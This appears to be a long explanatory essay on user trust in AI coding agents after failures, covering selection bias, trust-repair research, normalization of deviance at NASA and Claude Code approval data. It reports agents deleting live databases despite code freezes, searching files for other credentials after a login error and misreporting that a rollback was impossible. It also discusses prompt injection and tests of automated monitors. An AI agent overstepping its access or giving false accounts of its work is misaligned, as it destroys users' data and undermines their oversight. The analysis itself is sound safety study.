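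The effect occurs even when no one quits completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, describes an option that pays zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the first two results averaged above zero, but only once more if they didn't. An early average of +1 is expected to shrink to about +0.17 after the ten extra trials, while an early average of −1 is expected to shrink only to about −0.67 after the one extra trial. Across all learners, the final average is −0.14, and 59% of learners end up with a negative average, even though each only averaged the results they saw. Denrell also shows that perfectly Bayesian learners have no bias on average, but that under standard assumptions most of them still end up too pessimistic when good early results lead to more trials.

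For a rare, bad outcome, the hot stove effect works against the effect of small samples. The two effects were about equally strong in an experiment by Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*. In it, 42 students in Japan chose 400 times between a sure 3 points and an 80% chance of 4 points, and saw only the result of the option they picked. They took the risky option 48% of the time, compared with 63% in an earlier study of the same problem. Fujikawa attributes the low figure to the hot stove effect, although the two groups of students may have differed in other ways.

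Individual students varied widely around the average. Five of the 42 took the risky option more than 90% of the time, while eight took it less than 4% of the time. Two of those eight never tried it, so they can't have been reacting to a loss from it, but three tried it once and never chose it again. An average rate of delegation among agent users could likewise combine people who delegate nearly everything with others who gave up early.

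The selection bias that distorts surveys of current users also distorts the advice they give. Suppose 0.1% of tasks end in a costly failure, and each failure has a 50% chance of making the user quit. The users who remain after 500 tasks will have had failures in only about 0.05% of their tasks. If everyone quit after their first failure, the remaining users would have had none. A newcomer who asks long-standing users how often costly failures happen will get an estimate that is too low, even if those users are honest and remember everything correctly.

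People who quit using agents can keep learning about them from colleagues who may still use them. Fujikawa notes that the clearest evidence of people underweighting rare events comes from experiments that remove the hot stove effect, in which people avoid an option after a bad outcome and so stop learning about it. Some of these experiments remove it by also showing people what the other option would have paid. But what quitters hear from colleagues may be much less balanced than that, because a spectacular deletion can get millions of views while people rarely post about routine tasks that went fine.

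### Whether experienced users are calmer because they are safer

In Mittal and colleagues' survey, people who had been through a failure rated it as less serious than people who only imagined one, and were more willing to delegate again. Their failures may have been milder, and people who quit after a failure may be missing from the survey. Research on rare losses suggests another explanation, that avoiding losses by luck has reassured these users. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, call description and experience "powerful but imperfect teachers" of risk. The people who only imagined a failure were working from a written scenario and may have been too worried, while those who had experienced one may have been too calm.

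A more favourable explanation is that experienced users have learned to limit the damage from failures. Someone who keeps tested backups and has the agent work on a copy of the database has good reason to be calmer about a deletion. But experienced users most often responded to failures by writing a new instruction, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The pattern can also arise with natural disasters. Reinhardt's *Imagining Worse than Reality* compared people's responses to real and hypothetical hurricanes and found stronger reactions to the hypothetical ones. This difference is weak evidence that anyone has become safer, because living through a hurricane may teach people to prepare for the next one but gives them no control over the storm.

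A study could help separate these explanations by following users from their first task, including those who quit, and recording what the agent could access, whether a working backup existed, and what the user lost in each failure and near miss. If people learn to contain failures, the loss per failure should fall as the same person gains experience, and the calmest users should be those whose agents have the most limited access and who have the best backups. If people are calm because they have been lucky, their calm should depend on how long they have gone without a serious loss, whatever safeguards they have. If the main cause is that frightened or unlucky users leave, those who stay should already have been calmer, or had fewer bad failures, in their first few weeks.

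Experiments could test these explanations more directly. Researchers could give a random half of experienced users an accurate failure rate, calculated from many thousands of other people's tasks. Users who had been relying on a lucky record should then cut the agent's access or check its work more closely, while those who had already limited what a failure could cost them would have much less reason to change. To test the effect of near misses, researchers could stage a deletion in a sandbox, restore the data every time, and tell some participants that the recovery was routine and others that it was luck. If the second group then gave the agent less access, people's response to a near miss would depend partly on how the recovery was explained to them.

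## Trust repair: what restores confidence after a failure

Trust repair is any attempt to restore trust after a failure, such as an apology from the agent, an explanation from its maker or the announcement of a fix. Esterwood and Robert (2022), who study trust in robots, list four usual forms: apologies, denials, explanations and promises. A practical fix, such as a narrower permission, can also restore trust, and it can make another failure less likely.

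### The grounds of trust

Most of this research builds on a theory of trust between people at work. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, argue that people use three criteria to judge whether someone deserves trust. Ability is skill within a particular area, so an agent that writes good code may still be bad at managing servers. Integrity is keeping to principles that the other person finds acceptable, including doing what one said one would do. Benevolence is wanting to do good to that person for reasons other than profit.

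Mayer and colleagues were writing about parties who seem to act of their own will, so integrity and benevolence fit software awkwardly. An agent's integrity can mean little more than reliably following the rules it has been given, and its benevolence little more than acting in the user's interest. The company that makes the agent can have integrity and benevolence in the ordinary sense.

Mayer and colleagues also point out that people can cooperate without trust when outside controls protect them or they have no alternative. A user who takes away an agent's database password can therefore keep delegating to it even if their trust has not recovered.

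### Apology, denial and the kind of failure

An apology admits guilt, which should lower trust, but it also signals that the person means to do better. A denial avoids the admission but gives no sign of change. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) tested which works better in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*. They had 200 students play a manager hiring a tax accountant and watch a filmed interview with a candidate. The recruiter mentioned an accusation that she had filed a return understating a client's income. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax code well enough, and others that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

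The apology generally worked better when the candidate was accused of incompetence, and the denial worked better when she was accused of dishonesty. This pattern appeared in how honest she seemed, whether students would hire her and how much responsibility they would give her, but not in ratings of her competence or in the students' general willingness to put themselves at risk with her.

Kim and colleagues explain the difference by how people interpret a single act. One success is good evidence of skill, since an incompetent person couldn't have managed it, while one poor performance could be a skilled person's bad day. People judge honesty the other way round. One honest act is weak evidence, because dishonest people often behave honestly when it suits them, but a single theft is enough for others to consider someone a thief. Apologising for incompetence therefore does little harm, while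 apologising for dishonesty confirms that the person was dishonest.

In a second experiment, 444 students also saw an official ruling that the candidate was guilty or innocent. The pattern held on four of the five measures. Being caught in a false denial usually reduced trust in her, but when the charge was dishonesty, a guilty candidate who had denied it was rated barely worse on most measures than one who had confessed. The response that restores the most trust can therefore be false. Neither confessing nor denying seems to have restored trust completely, judging by the ratings of a separate group who had watched the interview up to the accusation. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Silence Speaks Volumes*, found that refusing to confirm or deny was also a poor response to both kinds of accusation.

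### What a broken instruction counts as

When an agent deletes data during a code freeze, it looks most like a failure of integrity, because the agent was given the rule and broke it. Esterwood and Robert suggest that a robot that ignores feedback or acts directly against a person's wishes might violate benevolence, though they add that robot researchers had not explicitly examined such cases. The deletion could also be a failure of ability, if the agent lost track of the instruction during a long session or didn't recognise that a command counted as a change.

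The accountant did the same thing in both versions of Kim and colleagues' experiment, and only the supposed reason differed. So a user who blames a broken freeze on a lack of ability will find it easier to forgive than one who blames it on a lack of integrity.

Many people probably see an AI agent's disobedience as a defect. In *Who's Sorry Now*, a study of chatbot apologies by Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), 162 participants rated how far chatbots have minds, intentions, feelings and similar traits. The average rating was 2.39 out of 7, and about two-thirds of their comments stressed that chatbots lack human qualities. Users may go back to an agent that ignored a direct order partly because it is hard to feel betrayed by something that has no intentions.

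But this forgiving attitude can mislead users. People excuse a skilled person's bad day because they assume the person still has the skill and will usually perform well. An agent's skill at writing code doesn't guarantee that it will respect a code freeze. If it ignored the freeze because the instruction got lost in a long session, the same thing may happen in the next long session, whatever the user calls the failure.

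### What words do for trust in machines

Apologies by machines have a mixed record of repairing trust. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, count three robot studies in which apologies repaired trust and three in which they didn't. Their later meta-analysis of 22 studies of trust repair by robots also found apologies unreliable, according to Hindi (2025) in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*.

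The wording of an apology affects how people receive it. Ashktorab and colleagues showed participants short exchanges in which a user called Alice caught a chatbot in a mistake. The chatbot had given her stereotyped career advice, invented a citation or got the time of a reservation wrong. Participants then chose between pairs of apologies, which were rote (only "sorry"), empathic (acknowledging the harm) or explanatory (giving the cause).

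People preferred an explanation after the chatbot gave a wrong reservation time and an empathic apology after it gave stereotyped career advice. No preference was statistically clear after it invented a citation. Explanations were the most popular response overall, but 12% of the reasons people gave for rejecting one were that it made excuses or shifted the blame. The chatbot's explanation for the career advice had pointed to biases in its training data.

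These results show which apologies people like, but not whether an apology restores trust, because the study had no version without an apology for comparison and every exchange ended with the chatbot giving a correct answer and Alice thanking it.

Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, did measure trust over time, in a computer game in which 38 people fought fires alongside a robot. Halfway through, the robot refused a call for help for 30 seconds. Half the players saw only "I'm busy", while the rest learned that it had to help someone leave the building first. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell by about as much in both groups:

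| Message | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation did not measurably reduce the initial loss of trust, but it seems to have helped trust recover as the robot became useful again. The result was weaker on a longer questionnaire, where trust fell by almost the same amount with an explanation (5.79 points) as without one (6.35). The robot also had an excellent reason for refusing. An agent that deletes a database during a freeze has no such reason, so its explanation can't show that the user was wrong to be upset.

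Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, compared several kinds of message in one experiment. Sixteen people each handled 60 deliveries of medicine in a simulated hospital, and could either send a robot alone or steer it themselves. A robot sent alone failed a quarter of the time, then gave one of four kinds of message. The researchers used a statistical model to infer from people's choices whether their trust was high or low, and how each event changed it:

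| What happened | Chance that high trust stayed high | Chance that low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Failure, then denial | 0.88 | 0 |
| Failure, then short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Failure, then long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Failure, then apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |

Denial best protected the trust people still had, presumably because it gave them something else to blame, but it did not restore lost trust. A long explanation could restore lost trust, but one successful delivery was about twice as likely to. By the model's estimates, three successes in a row would restore low trust about half the time (1 − 0.79³ = 51%). The long explanations also described a remedy, such as a staff member cleaning a dirty camera lens, so news of a fix may have mattered more than the extra detail.

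With only 16 participants, small differences such as 0.88 against 0.83 may be due to chance. The experiment had no condition in which the robot failed and said nothing, so it can't show whether any of these messages was better than none.

The scoring gives another reason for caution. A robot sent alone earned 50 points if it succeeded and lost 100 if it failed, while steering it by hand earned 30. At a success rate of 75%, sending it alone earned an average of 12.5 points, so participants would have scored more by steering every time. (Steering also took effort, which the scoring did not include.) Yet people with high trust sent the robot alone 91% to 100% of the time, depending on the difficulty of the delivery, and people with low trust still did so about half the time. Judged by points alone, a message that kept trust high led people to continue choosing the worse option.

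Promises can also backfire, because they raise expectations that the agent must then meet. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, describe one study in which a robot's promise to do better raised trust more than an explanation did. In another, a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing.

### Fixing the mistake, and making it again

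Tabatabaei and colleagues ran their own experiment on robots that recognise their mistakes but keep making them. The 54 participants each solved six shape puzzles with a robot that failed in the second, fourth and sixth. Each time, it froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to pick one up. After each failure it showed one of three levels of awareness. An unaware robot carried on as if nothing had happened. A partly aware one said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the person to make any repairs. A fully aware robot named the error, apologised and corrected it if there was anything to fix.

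Average trust in the robot fell from 6.66 out of 7 before any failure to 5.69 after the first. When the robot misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up, people trusted it significantly more if it showed either level of awareness than if it showed none. Awareness made no clear difference after a freeze, which some people mistook for ordinary processing.

Trust was not significantly higher with full awareness than with partial awareness, so a vague apology worked about as well as a correct diagnosis with a repair, though a larger experiment might find a difference. The researchers had scripted all three failures in advance, so the robot's awareness affected people's trust without changing the robot's reliability.

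Repeating the same failure did not damage trust statistically significantly less than making three different ones, although the paper's abstract suggests it did. The clear difference was in perceived intelligence. After the second failure, people who had seen two different mistakes rated the robot as less intelligent than people who had seen the same mistake twice.

Tabatabaei and colleagues also cite work by Lane and others in which robots restored more trust by correcting their own mistakes unasked than by waiting for permission. This is harmless when a robot is holding a puzzle piece, but it may be the wrong lesson for an agent with login keys. Cursor's agent destroyed PocketOS's data while trying, unasked, to fix a problem with its credentials. Designing agents to win trust through independent repairs could encourage behaviour that leads to some costly failures.

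Verbal repair also has limits when failures continue. *Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) tested four verbal strategies for repairing trust in robots that failed repeatedly. Robert told the University of Michigan that "after three violations and repairs, trust cannot be fully restored", and this held for all four strategies. Esterwood advised that a robot should master a task before trying to regain people's trust in its ability to do it.

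After a machine's third failure, trust can remain below its old level and still be high enough for people to keep using it. Webb and colleagues add that the failures in this work kept occurring, so trust may not have had time to recover between them. Trust has far more opportunity to recover when a coding agent completes hundreds of tasks between failures.

### Whom users blame

Attribution is a person's judgment about what caused an event. It affects trust because some causes are easier to remove than others. Users who blame a careless prompt or a login key with too many permissions can fix that, and then have less reason to expect the agent to fail the same way again.

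In the three opening cases, the user or his company found a cause of this kind: Grigorev's own decisions, PocketOS's overpowered token and Replit's shared database. It is unclear from their accounts whether the explanation made the three men willing to continue or whether they looked for one that would let them continue.

Self-blame seems less common with chatbots. In Ashktorab and colleagues' study, the user's own input or behaviour came up in 12% of reactions to the wrong reservation time, 10% of reactions to the stereotyped advice and 4% of reactions to the invented citation. Users of agents have more reason to blame themselves, since they usually decide what the agent can access. Blaming something other than the system seems to protect trust. Webb and colleagues cite a navigation study in which a robot's explanation repaired trust best when it attributed the failure to outside causes,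 and worst when it attributed it to the robot's integrity.

Users who blame a loss on the permissions they gave an agent may be right, but they have identified only one of two causes. An agent destroys data only if it attempts something destructive and its access lets the attempt succeed. If an agent makes such an attempt once in 500 tasks and its access lets half of the attempts succeed, the chance of a loss is 0.1% per task. A user who blames the permissions and narrows them so that only 2% of attempts succeed lowers that chance to 0.004%, a 96% reduction. But the agent is still as likely to make the attempt, so the original risk returns if the user later gives it equally broad access.

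Blaming the prompt is less reassuring, because after any failure a user can think of an instruction that might have prevented it. Someone who always blames the prompt will never learn anything about the agent. Blaming the prompt also suits the companies involved. A supplier who points out that the customer could have chosen safer settings may well be right, but the remark also shifts blame, as the robots' denials did in the delivery experiment.

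### Written confessions

After an agent causes a disaster, its user often asks why, and the reply can read like a full confession. Cursor's agent wrote one after deleting PocketOS's data, and its line "I violated every principle I was given" appeared in a headline. In such a reply, the agent names the rules, admits breaking them and offers no excuse, which is most of what people expect of a sincere apology.

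Kim and colleagues' results suggest that admitting to what looks like a breach of integrity is a bad way to restore trust. Users may react differently when the admission comes from a machine. Someone who thinks of the agent as a tool may be reassured that it has at least identified the fault, much as people preferred robots that noticed their own errors.

A person's apology carries some information because admitting a mistake can have consequences. An accountant who does so, for example, may lose their job. Ashktorab and colleagues observe that people often struggle to apologize, while chatbots don't because they have learned from vast amounts of human writing. If an agent that will repeat the failure apologizes just as easily as one that won't, the user can't tell from the apology which kind they have.

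Bayes' rule shows how little it is worth. Suppose a user thinks there is a 30% chance that whatever made the agent ignore a freeze has gone. An agent without the fault would apologise 98% of the time when challenged about the old failure, and an agent with it 95% of the time. After reading the apology, the user should put the chance at

(0.30 × 0.98) / (0.30 × 0.98 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 31%.

Suppose the user instead recreates the situation in a sandbox. An agent without the fault would respect the freeze 99% of the time, and an agent with it 40% of the time. One successful replay raises the chance that the agent doesn't have the fault from 30% to 51%, and five in a row raise it to 98% if the replays are independent. A replay is far more informative than an apology, even though a faulty agent often passes it.

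An apology in a chat window also doesn't retrain the model. A new session normally starts from the same model, with no record of the apology unless the user or the software saved something from the old session. Some people seem to expect the AI to learn from its mistakes. Ashktorab and colleagues found a belief that the AI could learn or improve in 14% of reactions to the invented citation, and one participant thought making the reservation error once should be enough to stop the chatbot from repeating it. Saving a lesson in the agent's instructions carries it into new sessions, but the agent may ignore that instruction as it did the last one.

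The agent's account of what happened may also be wrong. Lemkin's agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but it worked when he tried it. An agent writes its explanation afterwards, from whatever record of the session it still has, so the explanation can be plausible without identifying the real cause. An angry user who asks why the agent broke the rules is prompting it to answer about rule-breaking, even if the real problem was a misread file or a missing safeguard. Ashktorab and colleagues mention chatbots' tendency to flatter as an obstacle to good apologies, and the same tendency could lead an agent to agree too readily with the user's accusation.

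Some explanations are true but useless. In the invented-citation example, the chatbot said it makes mistakes because it relies on patterns in its training data without checking them in real time. It produces correct answers the same way, so this doesn't explain why it got this answer wrong or when it will make another mistake.

A confession is still worth reading because it may name a command the agent ran, a key it used or a file it found, and the user can look for each in the logs. If the confession and the logs disagree, the user should believe the logs.

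### Testing whether anything has changed

Trust is repaired when the user regains confidence in the agent, whereas trustworthiness is repaired when a better agent, narrower access or a stronger safeguard makes losses less likely or smaller. Either can happen without the other. People regained trust in the puzzle robot even though it kept failing on schedule, while a company that quietly closes a security hole makes its agent safer without increasing anyone's trust in it.

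Users can start by asking whether a fix would have prevented the last loss even if the agent had behaved just as badly. Replit's separation of test data from live data meets this standard, because an agent confined to test data could have ignored the freeze without changing the live records. Railway's 48-hour delay also meets it, because the customer has time to reverse a deletion that the agent should never have ordered. A promise to respect the next freeze does not, because it depends on the same behaviour that went wrong.

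It also matters whether software enforces a limit or the agent is merely instructed to observe it. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, examined the code of 12 open-source personal-agent projects and found both kinds of limit, which can look the same in conversation. They also interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own AI companions, and found that enforced limits were typically added after something had broken down. These users were unusually committed, but they sensibly concluded that an instruction is not always enough.

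A user can test an enforced limit directly by using the agent's own login keys to try the deletion that caused the trouble, this time on disposable data. If the system refuses, the agent can't delete data that way. The user should then try other ways, because an agent blocked from using one command may still be able to do the same thing with a short program. For this reason, taking away the key is safer than blocking a list of commands that use it.

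If the fix was meant to change the agent's behaviour, the user can replay the failed task in a sandbox, with the same instructions and a session of similar length. If the agent respects the freeze 14 times in a row, the user can rule out, at 95% confidence, that it still breaks the freeze one time in five under those conditions. Ruling out one time in 100 would take about 300 clean replays. It helps to run the old version too, if it is still available. If the old version also passes every time, the replay isn't reproducing the original problem and can't show whether the fix worked.

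Costly failures are too rare for one user to measure their rate in ordinary work. Smaller lapses, such as broken instructions or unrequested deletions caught in time, are more common, so users can count these instead. If an agent broke instructions in 8 of 100 tasks before an update and in 1 of 100 similar tasks after it, chance is an unlikely explanation, but a fall from 4 to 1 could easily be chance. Fewer small lapses don't guarantee fewer costly failures, since the two may have different causes, but they are better evidence of improvement than the agent's own assessment.

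Passing a test justifies restoring only the access that the test covered. If an agent has respected a freeze on a test database 14 times, users have some reason to trust it with other freezes, but no added reason to trust it to send email. Mayer and colleagues similarly note that a person trusted with technical analysis may not be the right one to contact an important customer.

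## Normalization of deviance: how skipped checks become routine

Normalization of deviance happens when a group comes to accept departures from its own safety standard because nothing bad followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described it in a 1996 book about *Challenger*, the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Critics of AI agents have since applied the term to people and companies that let agents act with fewer and fewer checks. For example, a user who has just lost a database may read every command the agent proposes for a week or two. If nothing goes wrong, they may read fewer the next month and turn the prompts off the month after, without ever deciding that the precaution was unnecessary.

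### The O-ring record

The shuttle's booster rockets consisted of steel segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them. Each joint had a primary ring and a secondary one as a backup. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in 1986, found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had expected hot gas to reach the rings at all. When flights proved them wrong, they increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable:

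| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas ate 0.053 inches into a primary ring | The formal review before the next flight left it out |
| February 1984 | Gas damaged primary rings in two joints | Engineers calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most. A ring missing 0.095 inches had sealed in the laboratory, so NASA approved the next flight |
| January 1985, the coldest launch so far | Gas got past several primary rings, and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable" |
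| April 1985 | One primary ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, and the secondary ring behind it lost 0.032 | NASA imposed a launch constraint in July, then waived it for six flights in a row |

The 1984 limit left a margin of about 5%, and the worst damage of April 1985 was nearly twice the supposed maximum. NASA explained that the calculation assumed the ring would seal, and this one hadn't, probably because the leak test before launch was too gentle to reveal the fault. NASA then raised the test pressure. But when a commissioner suggested that the criteria for flying had risen along with the damage, the manager of the booster project agreed.

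Vaughan describes this history as a cycle. It begins with a standard, in this case that gas should not touch the rings. Then a signal of danger appears, such as the burnt ring of 1981. Engineers study it and reinterpret it as acceptable, for reasons that seem good to them, and the shuttle returns safely. The accepted damage becomes the new baseline, so they compare the next flight with what earlier flights survived instead of with the original design. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, calls the first acceptance the critical one because it set a precedent. Each later decision looked minor, and the people involved didn't notice that the decisions were all moving in the same direction.

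The warnings were much less clear at the time than they look now. Sometimes engineers traced the damage to a specific cause, such as lint on a ring, corrected it, and then saw several flights without trouble. The damage of January 1985 followed three unusually cold nights, which nobody expected to happen again. By mid-1985 erosion was occurring on every flight, and engineers took its regularity as a sign that they understood the joint.

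NASA's own leak test helped make the damage regular. The test forced air through the joint, which made holes in the protective putty that could let hot gas reach the rings. The commission found that in one type of joint, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88% as NASA increased the test pressure.

Vaughan's *System Effects* also describes how NASA's organisation kept the cycle going. Its funding depended partly on meeting the launch schedule, so engineers couldn't easily halt flights to investigate a fault that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Senior officials relied on the project teams for information, and each review passed the same reassuring conclusion further up. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", because the structure hid how serious the problem was even though nobody was concealing it. According to the commission, the people who made the final decision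 to launch *Challenger* didn't know the recent history of the O-rings or that Thiokol had at first advised against launching below 53°F.

### Telling it apart from carelessness and from learning

Vaughan had expected to find misconduct. She tells Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that NASA's managers looked to her like people who "threw caution to the wind" until she read the original documents and found that they had followed their decision process. She concluded that the disaster came from conformity, not rule-breaking. However, the commission found that the booster project never reported the July 1985 launch constraint to a higher level of management, which NASA's rules required. Still, the decisions to fly with damaged rings went through formal reviews, unlike an employee's decision to quietly ignore a rule.

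Complacency, or feeling safe enough to stop paying attention, doesn't describe these engineers well either. Vaughan reports that the religious ones prayed before every launch and that everyone felt sick with nerves during the countdown. They kept testing the rocket but still approved each flight.

Habituation means responding less to something after it has happened many times. A person who clicks "approve" for the fiftieth time without reading the command hasn't judged whether it is acceptable, whereas NASA's engineers made and recorded such a judgment before every flight. Fewer and more noticeable prompts may help with habituation, but they won't help a group that reads the warning carefully and decides the risk is acceptable.

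Normalization of deviance is hardest to distinguish from justified learning, because some standards are too strict and experience can reveal this. A firm might require its staff to approve every command, then drop the rule for an agent that works only on a disposable copy of the code. Its reason for dropping the rule would still apply even if the agent behaved badly. NASA accepted damage to the primary ring on the grounds that the secondary ring would hold. But in December 1982 it had officially reclassified the joint as one where the secondary ring might not work, and its managers continued to rely on that ring.

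A run of safe outcomes is often weak evidence. Before *Challenger*'s last flight, shuttles had flown 24 times without a disaster, which could rule out only a loss rate above about 12% per flight (at 95% confidence). The damage to the rings was more informative, and it suggested danger. The night before the launch, managers looked at the temperatures of the damaged flights and saw no pattern. If they had included the undamaged flights, they would have seen damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. *Challenger*'s joints were at 31°F. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about one in 300.

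### The charge against AI companies

Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, discusses an essay of the same name by Johann Rehberger, a security researcher. Rehberger argues that companies treat the output of language models as reliable although the models don't follow instructions consistently. The danger is greatest when an attacker is involved, for example by hiding instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read (prompt injection). Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies let agents take more consequential actions and cut back on human oversight. In Rehberger's words, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Willison had a related worry that people might not care about prompt injection until it causes a loss big enough to make headlines.

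Rehberger is right that a record without incidents is weak evidence about the risk of attack. It is weaker evidence about attacks than about accidents, because accidents tend to become more frequent as people use an agent more, while attackers can wait until a target is worth the trouble. A firm whose agent has done 10,000 tasks without an attack may have learned only that nobody has tried.

A company would learn more from having someone attack its agent on purpose than from an absence of known attacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of auto mode, a setting in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions instead of asking the user. An outside company tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on three Claude models, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. The testers had tuned their attacks against an older model, whereas real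 attackers would adapt theirs. The result is still evidence of security, so Rehberger's criticism applies less to a company that runs such tests and acts on them.

It is also unclear what standard these companies have departed from. NASA had a written design requirement, and the burnt O-rings violated it. A company that never required human approval for its agent's actions may be reckless, but it hasn't drifted from its own standard.

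### What users approve

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked most users by default to approve commands and changes to files. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published that February, found that new users turned on full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By the time users had 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.)

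Auto-approve use increased gradually, which Anthropic interprets as growing trust, though it acknowledges that some users may simply have been changing a default they didn't like. Selection could also contribute. People uncomfortable giving an agent freedom are less likely to reach 750 sessions, so the average could rise even if no individual became more relaxed.

Users who do see prompts nearly always approve them. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic put the rate at 97%. However, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before it started work.

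We can't tell from the 97% approval rate whether users are careless, because missing one dangerous command barely changes the rate. Suppose that 1,000 prompts include 30 harmless commands the user doesn't want and one that would delete a database. A user who rejects all 31 approves 96.9% of the prompts, while a user who rejects only the harmless ones approves 97.0% and loses the database.

The contrast with plans is more informative because it shows that the same population of users doesn't approve everything it sees. A plan is written in ordinary language and covers many steps at once, so reviewing one may be a better use of a user's attention. But people can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different approach. A plan also doesn't include actions the agent decides on later, as when Cursor's agent ran into a login problem and deleted PocketOS's data.

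### Planting a dangerous command

To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring.

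Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers rejected six that the check missed, so adding human review to the check would have raised the total only slightly, to 943 commands, or 89.6%.

Testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands in longer sessions, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation could explain the drop, but the two figures come from different people because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random. If it didn't, testers who clicked through prompts quickly, and so were less careful from the start, may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts before the dangerous one appeared.

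Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results when it announced that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a bad command except perhaps their reputation with the research company. Someone working with the only copy of a customer database would presumably read commands more carefully. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve nearly 60% of them.

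Anthropic found a similar pattern in real work when it looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work, so auto mode may not account for the whole difference. Still, these users had their own projects at stake, and approving commands by hand didn't always protect them.

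### How well Vaughan's account fits

In Vaughan's account, a group departs from a standard it adopted itself. The nearest equivalent for Claude Code is Anthropic's advice, which users may never have accepted. The earlier post calls the option that skips every permission prompt "unsafe in most situations", yet Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in that mode. Some of these sessions run in a sandbox, where skipping prompts is reasonable. The concept fits better when a firm has its own rule, such as requiring a person to approve every change to a live system, and its staff gradually stop following it.

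Vaughan's cycle also requires a signal of danger, such as the burnt ring of 1981. A user who has approved 500 harmless commands hasn't seen one. The closest equivalents are small lapses by the agent that the user catches in time. In one example from Anthropic's log of incidents among its own staff, an agent hit a login error and started searching files for other keys. Cursor's agent did much the same at PocketOS. If users were normalizing deviance, they would see lapses like these and still give the agent as much freedom as before, or more. The usage figures don't show whether this happens, because they don't link what went wrong in a session to the settings the user chose afterwards.

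There is little evidence of reinterpretation either. Testers who approved a clearly dangerous command probably hadn't taken it in, so they couldn't have explained the danger away. Experienced users gave calmer ratings in Mittal and colleagues' survey, which would fit reinterpretation, but their failures may just have been milder.

The opening cases contain clear warning signs, but none of the three men described the failures as normal. Grigorev came closest to normalizing the risk when he left the live database within the agent's reach. He acknowledged the risk, though, and gave a reason for accepting it, which makes it easier for him to change his mind.

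The evidence that exceptions become a new baseline is much stronger. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission prompt. Anthropic found that 5% had allowed every command, and another 43% had allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same because an agent can write a Python program to delete files. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

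A busy user might create one of these rules to stop the agent asking about a harmless test script. The rule then applies to every later session until someone removes it, and the user may forget about it or never realise how much it allows. As at NASA, a small decision made for a sensible reason becomes the starting point for later ones. But NASA's engineers had to defend their decisions again before each flight, while a setting stays in force without anyone reviewing it.

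Anthropic's point of comparison also shifted. In its earlier post, it called the automated check "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. In the August announcement, it asks whether the check is at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". That comparison is fair for most customers, because it describes what they would otherwise do, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But a standard based on actual behaviour falls as people become more careless. A check that caught 10% of dangerous commands would fail if testers caught 13.6%, but pass if they caught only 5%. This probably doesn't affect Anthropic's conclusion, because an 89% catch rate is far above both figures, though it could matter for a company with a weaker check.

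### Watching instead of approving

Anthropic attributes the February figures to a difference in how experienced users supervise. New users approve each action in advance, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. On this view, users can oversee an agent effectively without approving every step, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

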